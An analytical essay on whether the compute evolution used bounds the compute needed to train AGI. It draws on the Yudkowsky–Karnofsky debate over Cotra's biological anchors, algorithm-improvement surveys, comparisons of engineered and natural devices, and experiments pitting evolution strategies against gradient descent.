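Yudkowsky says he dismissed the figure of 10^43 as ridiculously large when he saw it around 2006, although he hadn't foreseen that gradient descent would become the standard method. He had noticed that re-running evolution appealed to people because it required no idea of how a mind works, so almost any understanding of minds would allow methods that use less computation. Researchers also have every incentive to look for such methods. Since people rarely lose knowledge, he concludes that 10^43 was predictably too high and that an overestimate was always more likely than an underestimate.

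His best argument against using 10^43 FLOP as a median treats the methods as independent. Suppose evolutionary search and three other methods are all independent, and each has an even chance of needing less than 10^43 FLOP. There is only a one-in-sixteen chance that all four need more than that, so the figure is far above the median for M. Independence strengthens the argument because each added method is another chance to find one that needs less compute. Adding perfectly correlated methods would help much less.

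Humbali, a character Yudkowsky invented to represent a kind of false modesty, defends the median anyway. He argues that someone who is unsure should centre their estimate on the biological figure, for lack of anything better, and make the range wide. Yudkowsky replies that a wider distribution isn't necessarily a humbler one. A forecaster might reason that humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI and will probably take about as long again. That distribution is very wide, yet it implies about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years. The even spread over orders of magnitude, which may look like an admission of ignorance, has the same problem. With a floor of 10^27 and a ceiling of 10^60, it implies 88% confidence that four more orders of magnitude won't be enough.

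Karnofsky thinks it is perfectly reasonable to challenge 10^43 as a median, but he finds it hard to see how the figure could be irrelevant. He suspects that the person in Yudkowsky's dialogue who calculated it meant something closer to a soft upper bound. If so, that person was wrong to conclude that AGI wasn't coming any time soon, because an upper bound is compatible with AGI arriving next year.

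In the passages Karnofsky quotes, Cotra accepted that routes needing less compute should make her probabilities too low, but she still treated the probabilities as rough central estimates because other simplifications pushed them up. She expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI by 2025, because a shortage of data or testing could hold developers back, and to understate the chance by 2075, because developers would probably have found a quite different route by then.

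Yudkowsky's argument from knowledge only works if the evolutionary figure is an upper bound. New knowledge reduces the compute needed from whatever the most efficient known method really requires. If evolutionary search really needed 10^60 FLOP and new knowledge cut that by ten orders of magnitude, the requirement would still be 10^50, and a forecast of 10^43 would have been too low. The claim that 10^43 was predictably too high therefore assumes that 10^43 was probably enough. Yudkowsky makes the same assumption in his example of the 1960 computer, where the most efficient route to AGI takes 10^43 operations.

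The character who speaks for Open Philanthropy notices a similar tension in Yudkowsky's criticism of Cotra, since he can't easily call her estimate too high while denying that it is a soft upper bound. The character also asks why the same reasoning wouldn't have led him to tell Moravec in 1988 that AI would arrive *before* 2010. Yudkowsky admits that he did talk that way as a teenager, and that he owned a T-shirt reading "Singularity 2005". He concedes that there is "some justice" in the point about bounds, but maintains that biological estimates are very little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. Separately, he says that Cotra's dates seem too late according to his own model.

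Moravec's case is different because he estimated the compute needed to run a brain and gave no method for producing one, whereas the evolutionary total is for a process that has worked at least once.

Yudkowsky's 1960 illustration, which puts gradient descent ten orders of magnitude below evolutionary search, does not link the two estimates either. Ten orders of magnitude is about the gap between the evolutionary figure, 10^43, and Cotra's middle estimate for neural networks, 10^33, which she reached from the brain's speed and from data on past training runs. Had the evolutionary figure been 10^60, her estimate for neural networks would have stayed the same and the gap would have been 27 orders of magnitude. The estimates would be perfectly correlated if somebody had measured the saving itself, since an evolutionary figure of 10^60 would then imply 10^50 for gradient descent.

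### Methods that stop improving

Yudkowsky doubted that the architecture behind Cotra's calculation could reach human intelligence at all. He expected that the exact architecture of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would level off not far beyond GPT-3's abilities if scaled up.

He had precedents for this. Support vector machines, an older machine-learning technique, didn't keep getting better as people gave them more compute. In 2007 the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how customers would rate films, averaged the results of 107 separate models. The team didn't train one much larger model instead because there was no standard way at that time to turn a lot more computation into better results. As far as anyone could tell, no finite amount of compute would have been enough for these methods to reach human-level intelligence.

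Karnofsky doesn't expect the exact GPT architecture to be enough either, but he thinks something fairly close to it would be a strong contender, especially after decades of further ideas and better training environments. He calls a slightly modified version of the assumption "tentative and probably true", while Yudkowsky calls the original "tentative and probably false". Neither gives much evidence for his view. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later essay on Astral Codex Ten, no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had occurred as of 2026.

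The argument is a sound reason not to treat an estimate for neural networks as an upper bound on M, though its strength depends on how likely the networks are to level off. Someone who puts that chance at 30% can't set a finite 90% upper bound on N, the compute neural networks need. The evolutionary total doesn't help, because one method's success doesn't prevent another from leveling off.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Mark Xu offered a more general picture. Each algorithm keeps improving over some range of compute, beyond which more compute adds little, and new algorithms help largely by extending that range. Vanessa Kosoy then gave two conditions for a biological figure to be an upper bound in this picture. Researchers must find the best algorithm for a given amount of compute soon after that compute becomes available, and evolution must not be able to find algorithms that researchers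 can't. Researchers would then match evolution with the same amount of compute if it used the best algorithm, and with less if it used a worse one.

Karnofsky's claim that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did depends on Kosoy's conditions. They are plausible over several decades, though nobody has shown that they hold. Kosoy also pointed out that they don't justify estimates based on scaling a current network to the size of a brain, since the network's performance may level off and researchers may have to replace it. The evolutionary total is therefore easier to defend as an upper bound than the neural-network estimates that Cotra gave most weight, even though developers are much more likely to do what those estimates describe.

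### Savings that need a different kind of algorithm

The sceptic in the thread under Karnofsky's reply sharpened the argument. If cutting the running time by ten orders of magnitude usually requires a different kind of algorithm, the original running time is no longer a guide to how much compute the new one needs. The chance that some other algorithm works with 10^30 operations would be about the same whether brute-force evolution needs 10^43 or 10^70.

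The defender of the bound disagreed about how algorithms behave. For traditional problems, such as finding paths through networks of connected points or satisfying many constraints at once, the defender thought it was routine to cut the number of operations from 10^40 to 10^30, and said the slow and fast algorithms often have strong similarities. Even when two approaches are very different, the defender argued, the running time of one is often a useful indicator of the other's. The defender thought this was also true of machine learning, but had much less data there.

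The sceptic can justify "no meaningful difference" only if the correlation is extremely close to zero. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the illustrative forecaster gives neural networks a 21% chance of succeeding with 10^30 FLOP if evolution needs 10^43, and a 12% chance if it needs 10^70. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because 10^70 is 25 orders of magnitude above what the forecaster expected, and anyone that surprised should doubt the figure before applying the formula so far from familiar values. Still, someone who thinks the methods share a little difficulty can't treat the two figures as equivalent.

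An argument in Yudkowsky's essay supports the sceptic. He calculates that Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress implies that the compute needed for a given result fell roughly fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021. Taken literally, this means that 2006 techniques could have reproduced anything neural networks did in 2021 with fifty times the compute, and could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute AlphaGo used. He doesn't believe this, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers. If he is right, the big reductions came from methods that let people use compute in a new way, and a smooth rate of improvement hides them.

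Cotra replied in the comments that a good team, given the few years of preparation her definition allows, could have reached AlphaGo's level several years earlier with significantly more compute, though she wasn't sure how much more. This is a reasonable defence, but the definition lets the team invent part of the new method during those years. The compute requirement for old techniques then depends partly on knowledge that nobody had yet, which makes it hard to tell whether compute or knowledge made the difference.

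The sceptic's argument is a good objection to using the evolutionary total to predict how much compute a particular alternative needs, but it doesn't weaken the bound on M.

### Two paths through the same space

A commenter under Karnofsky's reply who had studied Yudkowsky's essay closely described the disagreement in terms of search. Evolution and human research both search for intelligent designs, but evolution accumulates blind changes while researchers can act on an insight. They follow different paths, perhaps towards different kinds of design. The commenter argued that the length of one path is little evidence of the length of the other unless the people who use the comparison show that the two are connected. He accepted that the computation needed to simulate evolution in enough detail would be an upper bound, but considered it too large to matter for timing.

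Karnofsky answered that Cotra's evolutionary hypothesis on its own still gave transformative AI about a 50% chance of arriving this century. That probability is high enough to matter to someone who expects AI to take much longer, but it doesn't help in choosing between 2030 and 2040 as the arrival date.

Another participant reversed the burden of proof, arguing that researchers' path depends on evolution's result because they know what evolution produced and partly copy it. Some work on neural networks is explicitly an attempt to reverse-engineer the brain, and the participant named DeepMind as an example. If researchers copied the brain completely, they would end up where evolution did, whatever route they took. The first commenter replied that copying with insight is a very different path from evolution's.

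Copying links what the two searches find more closely than how much compute they use. If AI systems end up resembling brains, the compute needed to run them should be related to the compute a brain uses. But if evolution had needed 10^60 FLOP to produce the same human brain, neuroscientists would have the same brain to study, and their work would be no harder. The participant's point is therefore a good reason to use the brain's speed when estimating running compute, but a poor reason to let the evolutionary total influence an estimate of training compute.

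Artificial networks copy only broad features of the brain, though, such as simple units with adjustable connections, and training has to find nearly everything else. Finding the rest may well be hard for some of the same reasons it was hard for evolution, so a small correlation remains plausible.

Adam Shimi, commenting under Yudkowsky's essay, added that the evolutionary figure is an upper bound on the whole human effort, including researchers' thinking, and that it isn't obvious how to express that thinking as compute. A crude estimate counts the computation their brains do. Ten thousand researchers at 10^15 FLOP per second each perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in ten years, more than thirteen orders of magnitude below the evolutionary total. Yet if Yudkowsky is right about gradient descent, ideas from a group of roughly that size reduced the compute needed by ten orders of magnitude. The insight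 that makes human research different from evolution adds almost nothing to a FLOP count, which is a good reason not to expect the two totals to be closely related.

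## Evidence from algorithms and engineered devices

The defender of the bound expected a slow algorithm's running time to be a useful guide to a faster one's, and the sceptic did not. Both argued from general impressions, but there are many cases to check, because programmers often start with a brute-force method, whose running time is easy to calculate, and find a faster one years later.

### How often algorithms improve

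In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) collected 113 algorithm families from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family contains all the algorithms for one problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. They counted a later algorithm as an improvement if the number of steps it needs in the worst case grows more slowly with the size of the input. The survey covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, so it isn't direct evidence about neural networks.

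Just under half of the algorithm families hardly improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. In the fastest-improving families, the first algorithm typically took a number of steps that grew exponentially with the size of the problem, and a later one took a number that grew only polynomially. Algorithms improved in rare, large jumps rather than smoothly, as hardware did.

The results also depend on the size of the problem.

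| Size of the input | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

Better algorithms reduce computation by a larger factor when the input is larger. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a new one, they reduce it by a factor of 15 with a hundred items and about four million with a hundred million items.

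The survey suggests that someone who knows only how much compute brute force needs for a problem should put much of their probability near that amount and a smaller share very far below it, rather than spreading it evenly over orders of magnitude. But many of the families that hardly improved may be poor models for evolutionary search. In some, the first algorithm was already the best possible. In others, researchers replaced one exponential algorithm with a faster exponential one, which Sherry and Thompson counted as no progress because neither could finish on a large input. Evolutionary search has obvious waste to remove, so a reduction in compute is more likely there than in a family picked at random.

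For one of the surveyed problems, a midpoint estimate would have been out of date within two years. The task is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander's brute-force method of 1977 takes about n³ steps, or 10^18 for a list of a million numbers. Any method has to read the list, which takes 10^6 steps, so the midpoint on a log scale is 10^12. Grenander soon found a method that takes n² steps, which equals the midpoint. Within two years of the original method, someone found one that takes about n log n steps, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane found one that takes n, the lowest possible.

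### Four problems with a floor and a ceiling

The defender's rule puts the median halfway, in orders of magnitude, between an amount of computation that has proved insufficient and an amount that would certainly be enough. Four well-known problems provide a rough test of this rule.

**Factoring.** RSA-240 is a 240-digit product of two primes, published as a challenge to find them. Trial division, which tries one possible divisor after another, would need about 10^119 divisions. The floor comes from a 232-digit number that a team factored in 2009 using almost 2,000 years of processor time, or about 10^20 clock cycles. RSA-240 stayed unfactored for another ten years. The midpoint on a log scale is about 10^70.

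Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, report factoring RSA-240 in about 1,000 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core working for a year. At 2.1 billion cycles per second, that is 7 × 10^19 cycles. The midpoint was therefore too high by fifty orders of magnitude. The floor was also slightly too high, partly because newer processors do more in each cycle and partly because the team chose its settings more carefully.

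They used the number field sieve, which finds divisors indirectly, using structure that trial division doesn't use. It collects billions of relations among numbers that factor into small primes, then multiplies a selection of them to get two squares, a² and b², that leave the same remainder when divided by the target N. N then divides (a − b)(a + b), so the largest common divisor of N and a − b is often one of N's prime factors.

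An estimate based on a more sophisticated method would have been much more accurate. In 1978 the inventors of the RSA code published a formula for the number of steps taken by the fastest factoring method they knew, Richard Schroeppel's, which also exploits squares and small primes. For a number the size of RSA-240, the formula gives about 4 × 10^25 steps, roughly six orders of magnitude more than the computation took some forty years later. Boudot and colleagues also used the number field sieve on another hard problem that protects encrypted messages, computing a discrete logarithm, for a number of the same size. This took 3,200 core-years, only about three times as much as factoring. Different problems can take similar amounts of computation when the methods for solving them share most of their techniques.

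**Go.** There are about 2 × 10^170 legal positions in Go, so a program that examined each one once would need at least that many operations. In early 2015, before AlphaGo, the best programs still played at the level of strong amateurs. A rough guess at the compute they could use in a game gives a floor of 10^17 FLOP. The exact value hardly matters, because any floor from 10^15 to 10^20 puts the logarithmic midpoint between 10^92 and 10^96. In 2017, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero by having it play against itself, and it became stronger than any human with roughly 10^23 FLOP of training.

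The comparison exaggerates the saving in compute, though, because exhaustive search would play Go perfectly and AlphaGo Zero doesn't. Human-level intelligence is more like playing well than playing perfectly. Evolution also produced it without searching every possible brain, so exhaustive search is a much worse method for Go than evolution was for intelligence.

In chess, too, the amount of computation that better algorithms save depends on the level of play. *Biological Anchors* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer championship, with a modern program. He writes that modern algorithms could have won that championship with about 50 times less computation, but that one basically can't scale the old algorithms up to the level programs reached by 2015. The saving at that higher level may therefore be unlimited.

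**Checkers** is a fairer comparison because the brute-force method and the better one have the same goal, to prove what happens when both sides play perfectly. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. By 1996 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta had worked out the result of every position with eight or fewer pieces, about 4 × 10^11 positions, but the game was still unsolved. The geometric midpoint of those two numbers is about 10^16. In 2007, after roughly 10^14 calculations, the team announced that perfect play leads to a draw. They had extended their results to positions with ten pieces and searched forward from the opening, skipping lines of play that couldn't change the result.

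**Matrix multiplication.** The schoolbook way to multiply two square tables of numbers with a thousand rows each takes 10^9 multiplications. The floor is 10^6, because any method must at least write down the million entries of the answer and there is no failed attempt to use instead. The midpoint on a log scale is about 3 × 10^7. In 1969 Volker Strassen found that if each table is split into four blocks, the two can be multiplied with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this within each block, down to single numbers, brings the total to 2.6 × 10^8. The method needs extra additions, and programmers apply it only a few times, if at all, so the saving in practice is usually much less than half.

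Later methods are better in theory, but Sherry and Thompson write that, as far as they know, nobody has implemented the Coppersmith-Winograd algorithm of 1990 or its successors, because their fixed overheads are enormous. Speedups in practice have mostly come from other sources. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* reports multiplying two tables of this size in about 40 milliseconds with a standard library and in more than two minutes with a simple Python program. Standard libraries generally do about the same number of multiplications as the simple program, but in an order and a form that suit the processor, so a program can run 3,000 times faster while using almost as many FLOP.

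| Problem | Floor | Ceiling | Midpoint | Outcome | Share of the way from floor to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring RSA-240 | 10^20 (2009) | 10^119 | 10^70 | 7 × 10^19 | 0% |
| Go | 10^17 (early 2015) | 2 × 10^170 | 10^94 | 10^23 | 4% |
| Checkers | 4 × 10^11 (1996) | 5 × 10^20 | 10^16 | 10^14 | 26% |
| Matrix multiplication | 10^6 (before 1969) | 10^9 | 3 × 10^7 | 2.6 × 10^8 to 10^9 | 81% to 100% |

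The midpoint was a poor prediction in factoring and Go, and a tolerable one in checkers. But an even spread makes every position between the floor and the ceiling equally likely, so four outcomes scattered from 0% to at least 81% are compatible with it.

The outcomes for factoring and Go, the two problems with an enormous range, were close to the floor, and the even spread does not account for this. The defender had suggested spreading probability over the logarithm of the exponent when the range is extreme. That would lower the medians to about 10^49 for factoring and 10^54 for Go, which are still far too high. The range in dispute for AI, from about 10^27 to 10^41 FLOP, is much closer in size to the range for checkers, where both versions of the rule came within about two orders of magnitude of the outcome.

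### How far the fast method's cost follows the slow one's

The commenter's question about 10^60 concerns a change in the ceiling, so it helps to know how much more compute the better method needs when the compute needed for brute force rises tenfold. One can calculate this for a single problem by increasing the input size.

Adding ten digits to the number being factored increases the compute needed for trial division by five orders of magnitude. According to the usual formula for the number field sieve, it multiplies the sieve's compute by only 2.7, or 0.43 orders of magnitude. The sieve's compute therefore rises by about 0.09 orders for each order that trial division's rises. The formula is a poor guide to absolute compute, though it is probably better for ratios. Without its unknown correction term, it gives 10^23.4 for RSA-240, more than three orders above the number of cycles used by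 the team that factored it.

The same calculation gives very different answers for other problems:

- about 0.94 for matrix multiplication, where Strassen's method replaces n³ with about n^2.81;
- one third for the largest sum in a list, where n³ became n;
- about 0.01 for arranging a search tree so that lookups are quick, where an exponential method gave way to one that takes about n log n steps.

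So the sceptic is nearly right about improvements from exponential to polynomial time, and the defender is right about smaller improvements. Both methods always need more compute for larger inputs, but how much more varies.

Comparing the four problems with one another gives a similar result. The correlation between the exponents of the ceiling and the outcome is about 0.95, but the outcome rises by only 0.08 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude in the ceiling. The correlation is very weak evidence because it comes from four hand-picked cases. The slope is slightly better evidence because the factoring formula gives almost the same value.

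### Which cases people remember

Two selection problems affect different numbers here. Famous algorithms are mostly ones that brought a large saving, and a brute-force method that is still the best available rarely becomes famous. The survey by Sherry and Thompson partly corrects for this by including algorithm families that did not improve, but it covers only problems that interested textbook authors.

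The other selection effect is that a case has an outcome only if somebody had enough computing power to finish the computation. Nobody could have finished one of 10^40 FLOP, so every outcome in the table lies below about 10^24 FLOP, however high the ceiling. That alone forces the slope across the four problems to be small. Chess can't appear in the table because nobody has solved it in the sense that Schaeffer's team solved checkers.

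Factoring avoids this problem because the formula applies to numbers that nobody has factored. RSA-2048, a challenge number of 617 digits, would take about 10^308 trial divisions or, by the formula, about 10^35 steps with the number field sieve. Going from RSA-240 to RSA-2048 thus adds 189 orders of magnitude to the number of trial divisions and 12 to the number of sieve steps, a slope of about 0.06. Factoring does have a low slope, but it is much less certain that this is typical, and the unsolved problems may well include many where the best method stays close to brute force.

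### Evolved and engineered devices

One weakness of algorithms as evidence is that none of them evolved. Engineering and evolution have both produced pumps, light sensors and flying machines, and Cotra's report used comparisons of this kind. Christiano, who assisted her, drew up the table that *Biological Anchors* reproduces. The figures below compare engineered devices with their natural counterparts.

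| Device | Measure | Compared with nature |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panel | efficiency | 10 times better |
| Artificial heart | energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Graphics processor | FLOP per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Chemical energy storage | time to repay the energy that building it took | 100 times worse |
| Locomotion | energy use | 100 times worse |
| Dialysis machine | energy use | 1,000 times worse |
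| Light sensor | overall performance for a given power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Solar panel | time to repay the energy that building it took | 10,000 times worse |
| Graphics processor | energy to manufacture | 10,000 times worse |

The ratios span five orders of magnitude, and the calculations behind them are rough. Christiano estimated that a dialysis machine draws 170 watts on average and guessed that kidneys use half a watt, a ratio of 340, which the table rounds up to 1,000. He took the typical gap to be two or three orders of magnitude, with a further two to four for manufacturing. Cotra applied a milder penalty, assuming that AI would need ten times as much computation per second as a brain, or about 10^16 FLOP per second. A guide from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, mentions nature's advantage as a reason to think that the lifetime anchor is too low.

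In the comments under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a participant who had called this argument crazy explained what would make it more convincing. The argument assumes that, at any given time, engineers lag behind nature by roughly the same factor in different fields. The participant wanted a method that other people could replicate, more devices, and a repeat of the comparison for devices from 1950 or 2000. The argument would also need a theory, perhaps that evolution and human designers are both so far from the best possible designs that a single quantity, the strength of the search, determines how well each does in any field. If true, this would be an excellent reason to expect a strong relation between what evolution achieved and what engineers can achieve.

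Judging from Christiano's notes, the gap seems to change at different speeds for different devices. A cheap processor from 2000 did about 500 million FLOP per second on 20 watts. He estimates that processors improved by about three orders of magnitude between then and the graphics processor in the table, so a comparison in 2000 would have put computers four or five orders of magnitude behind the brain. Light sensors seem to have improved very little between 2003 and 2008. The gap for processors is hard to use as a constant because it shrank from 30,000-fold to 30-fold within two decades.

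The list is also selective because it includes artificial organs only if engineers managed to build them. Christiano notes that many organs would be useless as implants if they were a hundred times less efficient, so few people have tried to build them. The table covers only the liver's storage of energy because researchers don't understand many of its functions well enough to copy them.

### Flight

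AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* describes a project to collect such cases more systematically. The project had no overall results when the page was written. Its most detailed study, AI Impacts (2020), compared the energy efficiency of flight in two animals and ten machines on two measures, which had opposite winners.

Whether machines or animals fly more efficiently depends on the measure. Measured by weight times distance per unit of energy, the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft, scores 112 kilogram-metres per joule, about 50 times the wandering albatross's 2.2. A Boeing 747 scores 0.61 and the Wright brothers' first aeroplane 0.04. Animals are more efficient when the measure is distance per unit of energy, ignoring weight. A monarch butterfly flies between 100 and 600 kilometres on a kilojoule, while the Zephyr flies 1.5 kilometres.

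Before AI Impacts added the Zephyr in October 2022, the albatross led every machine on the first measure, beating the 747 by a factor of nearly four, and the butterfly's lead on the second was about 10,000-fold rather than 200-fold. Adding this one aircraft changed both ratios by around two orders of magnitude and put a machine ahead on the first measure. The researchers call their results weak evidence about what animals or machines could achieve, since the sample is small and neither group was optimized for these measures alone.

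Kokotajlo used flight differently in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He suspected that the key factor was engines' power-to-weight ratio, and that people built flying machines soon after engines matched bird muscle on this measure. An assistant then collected data on historical engines, which showed that powered flight did arrive at about that time. Kokotajlo infers that the Wright brothers' insights determined who would fly first but had little influence on the decade in which it happened.

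His explanation is that a surplus of the deciding resource makes the design problem easier. With an engine 100 times as powerful, much cruder designs than the Wrights' could have flown, though Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine still wouldn't have worked. He also argues that the complexity of an evolved organ is very little evidence that a working substitute must be complex. Birds steer, soar and use energy in ways that people in 1900 couldn't reproduce, and aeroplanes flew without most of these abilities.

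Flight is a useful precedent for treating a biological quantity as a milestone, though Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence and would like to see whether it is typical. It is only one case, and its measure was easy to pick out in hindsight. The data were also incomplete, and many of the steam engine figures include the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes those engines look worse than they were.

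### What correlation these cases support

All the device comparisons are between finished products, on measures such as how much energy a heart uses or how much power a muscle produces. The corresponding figure for AI is the compute it takes to *run* a brain, and the comparisons support a fairly strong relation between that figure and the compute an AI system needs to run. Using the middle of each range, the six measures of device performance have an average gap of 1.75 orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. If someone's uncertainty about the brain's speed has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and the gap for AI comes from the same distribution as the gaps for devices, the correlation is about 0.8. The selective list of comparisons and the drift over time are reasons for a lower estimate.

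The evolutionary total is an estimate of the compute used in searching for a design, and none of these studies compares how much searching evolution and engineers needed. For flight, that would mean comparing the number of animals that lived and died while wings evolved with the number of gliders and wind-tunnel tests the Wrights used. The second number is so much smaller that it seems unlikely anyone could have predicted it from the first.

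The algorithms are therefore the best evidence here for training compute. In factoring, and across the four problems, the compute needed by the better method rises by less than a tenth of an order of magnitude for each order of magnitude in the compute needed by brute force. The illustrative forecaster's estimates for neural networks move by three quarters of the correlation for each order of magnitude, so a correlation of about 0.1 would produce the same response. Replacing 10^43 with 10^60 would then raise the central estimate for neural networks by a little over one order of magnitude.

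There are reasons to allow for a higher correlation. The cases include only finished computations, so they leave out problems where even good methods need a great deal of compute. Milder improvements such as Strassen's have slopes close to one. Evolution is also a much less blind search than trial division, so the compute it used should be a better guide. A correlation between 0.1 and 0.25 seems about right, though this range depends as much on judgement as on the cases. With a correlation in that range, learning that evolution took 10^60 FLOP would lower the forecaster's probability that neural networks succeed with 10^30 FLOP from about 20% to between 15% and 9%.

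A higher evolutionary figure should raise the estimate for neural networks only if the figure is high because intelligence is hard to find. In factoring, for example, a larger input makes the problem harder for every method, whereas an inefficient way of doing trial division slows only trial division. The published estimate of 10^60 FLOP comes from simulating every molecule, which is a similar inefficiency. A forecaster who learned that this was the whole reason for the higher number should not change the estimate for neural networks.

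## Evidence from machine learning: evolutionary search and gradient descent on the same tasks

Researchers have trained neural networks on the same task using gradient descent and, separately, a simple form of artificial evolution. These experiments come closer than any others to measuring N and E side by side, although the tasks require far less than human-level intelligence.

### How an evolution strategy works

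Most of these experiments use an evolution strategy (ES), one of a family of methods that dates back to the 1970s. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) uses a version that repeats three steps. Let θ be the list of the network's parameters.

1. Make n copies of the network and change every parameter of each copy slightly at random. Copy i has the parameters θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of draws from a bell curve and σ sets the size of the changes.
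2. Let each copy attempt the task, and record its score Fᵢ.
3. Move the original parameters towards the changes that scored well, by adding α/(nσ) × Σ Fᵢεᵢ to θ, where α sets the length of the step.

ES needs only the scores, so it would work even if the network's internal calculations were hidden. Gradient descent uses those calculations in a procedure called backpropagation. After the network processes some examples, backpropagation goes back through its layers and calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Salimans and colleagues estimate that leaving out backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation, so one gradient step takes about as much compute as scoring three copies on the same examples, however many parameters the network has.

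### Why the ratio should grow with the number of parameters

Evolution strategies (ES) get a single number from scoring each randomly changed copy of a network, while backpropagation computes one number for every parameter. In a network with many parameters, a random change is almost unrelated to the best direction, and averaging over more copies improves the estimate only slowly. If the changes are small and the score varies smoothly, the correlation between the ES estimate and the true gradient is at best about √(n/(n + d)), where n is the number of copies and d is the number of parameters. With 100 copies and a million parameters, this limit is about 0.01.

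Salimans and colleagues cite a 2011 analysis by Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny, who found that for general non-smooth problems the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of parameters, d. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) studied convex problems, which have no false optimum to get stuck in. They showed that methods which score random changes in pairs lose at most a factor of √d in their rate of convergence, and that this is close to the best possible in general. The two results agree because the error in such problems typically shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so losing a factor of √d in the rate means taking d times as many steps. In the worst case, then, ES would need roughly 10^10 times as much compute as gradient descent to train a network with 10^10 parameters, which matches Yudkowsky's rough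 guess for how much gradient descent saved.

ES can need extra steps even when it estimates its direction perfectly, because its average step follows the gradient of a blurred version of the score. *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2021) proves that plain gradient descent on a randomly blurred function can need many more steps as the number of parameters grows, even for simple functions.

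The worst case assumes that every parameter affects the score independently. Salimans and colleagues give a simple example where this is false. If a model predicts a number from a list of features, entering every feature twice doubles the number of parameters without making the problem harder. ES behaves exactly as before once the programmer halves the noise and the learning rate. The difficulty depends on how many directions in parameter space affect the score, and in a large network that may be a tiny fraction of d.

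The minimum number of evaluations also depends on the accuracy required. For one class of convex problems, *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) gives a minimum of 5m/16 evaluations, where m is the smaller of the number of parameters and a limit that depends on the accuracy. If a rough solution is good enough, m may be far smaller than the number of parameters. That weakens the worst-case argument, but it doesn't prove that a method needing so few evaluations exists.

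### Recognising digits

In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) measured the penalty on a task where backpropagation gives exact gradients. They trained a network with 3,274,634 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using 50 images per step. After 2,000 steps, gradient descent reached 98.69% accuracy, and ES with 10,000 copies per step reached 96.99%. The correlation between ES's direction and the true gradient was only 3.9%, slightly below the 5.5% that the formula gives.

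To estimate how much compute ES would need to match ordinary gradient descent, the researchers simulated it with gradient descent that had random noise added to each step, which was much quicker to run. With the noise set to give the same correlation as ES, the learning curve was almost identical to that of ES. With less noise, giving a correlation of 20%, accuracy reached 98.99% after 40,000 steps, compared with 99.11% for ordinary gradient descent. ES needed about 274,000 copies per step to reach that correlation. Since a gradient step takes as much compute as scoring three copies, ES needs about 90,000 times as much compute per step to nearly match gradient descent's accuracy. That ratio is one thirty-sixth of the number of parameters.

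Running ES for longer with fewer copies wouldn't have helped much. The noisy version equivalent to roughly 10,000 copies reached 98.39% after 40,000 steps, still less than gradient descent reached in 2,000. By then ES would have used more than 60,000 times as much compute.

### Games and simulated robots

The gap between evolutionary search and gradient descent is much smaller in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions. Backpropagation can't pass through the rules of a game or a simulated world, so gradient-based methods, like evolutionary search, have to estimate by trial and error which changes increase the reward.

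Salimans and colleagues compared ES with TRPO, a gradient-based method, on six simulated control tasks, most of which involved moving a jointed body. Both methods trained small networks with two layers of 64 units. The table gives the number of simulated time steps each method took to make half the progress that TRPO made in five million steps, followed by the ratio of the two methods' step counts for all of that progress.

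| Task | TRPO, millions of steps to halfway | ES, millions of steps to halfway | Ratio at halfway | Ratio at full progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Double pendulum | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 1.23 |
| Hopper | 1.03 | 3.73 | 3.64 | 6.94 |
| Half-cheetah | 1.70 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Swimmer | 1.82 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Walker | 2.27 | 12.9 | 5.69 | 7.88 |

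Tasks that took TRPO longer also tended to take ES longer. At halfway, the correlation between the two exponents is about 0.73, though it falls to 0.44 without the inverted pendulum, which was by far the easiest task for both. For each tenfold increase in the steps ES needed, TRPO's steps rise by about 0.35 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.09 in factoring. Six tasks are too few to establish a trend, but unlike factoring, they involve learning.

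They also trained networks on 51 Atari video games. ES played a billion frames of each game and A3C, a gradient-based method, played 320 million, but the network computation was about the same because ES doesn't use backpropagation or train a second network to predict rewards. ES scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. Some games were hard for both methods, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where ES scored 0 and A3C 53. In others, one method did far better. A3C scored 552 in Breakout and ES 9.5, while ES scored 11,200 in Kangaroo and A3C 106. So with about the same compute, one method's score on a game was sometimes almost no help in predicting the other's.

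### Fine-tuning large language models

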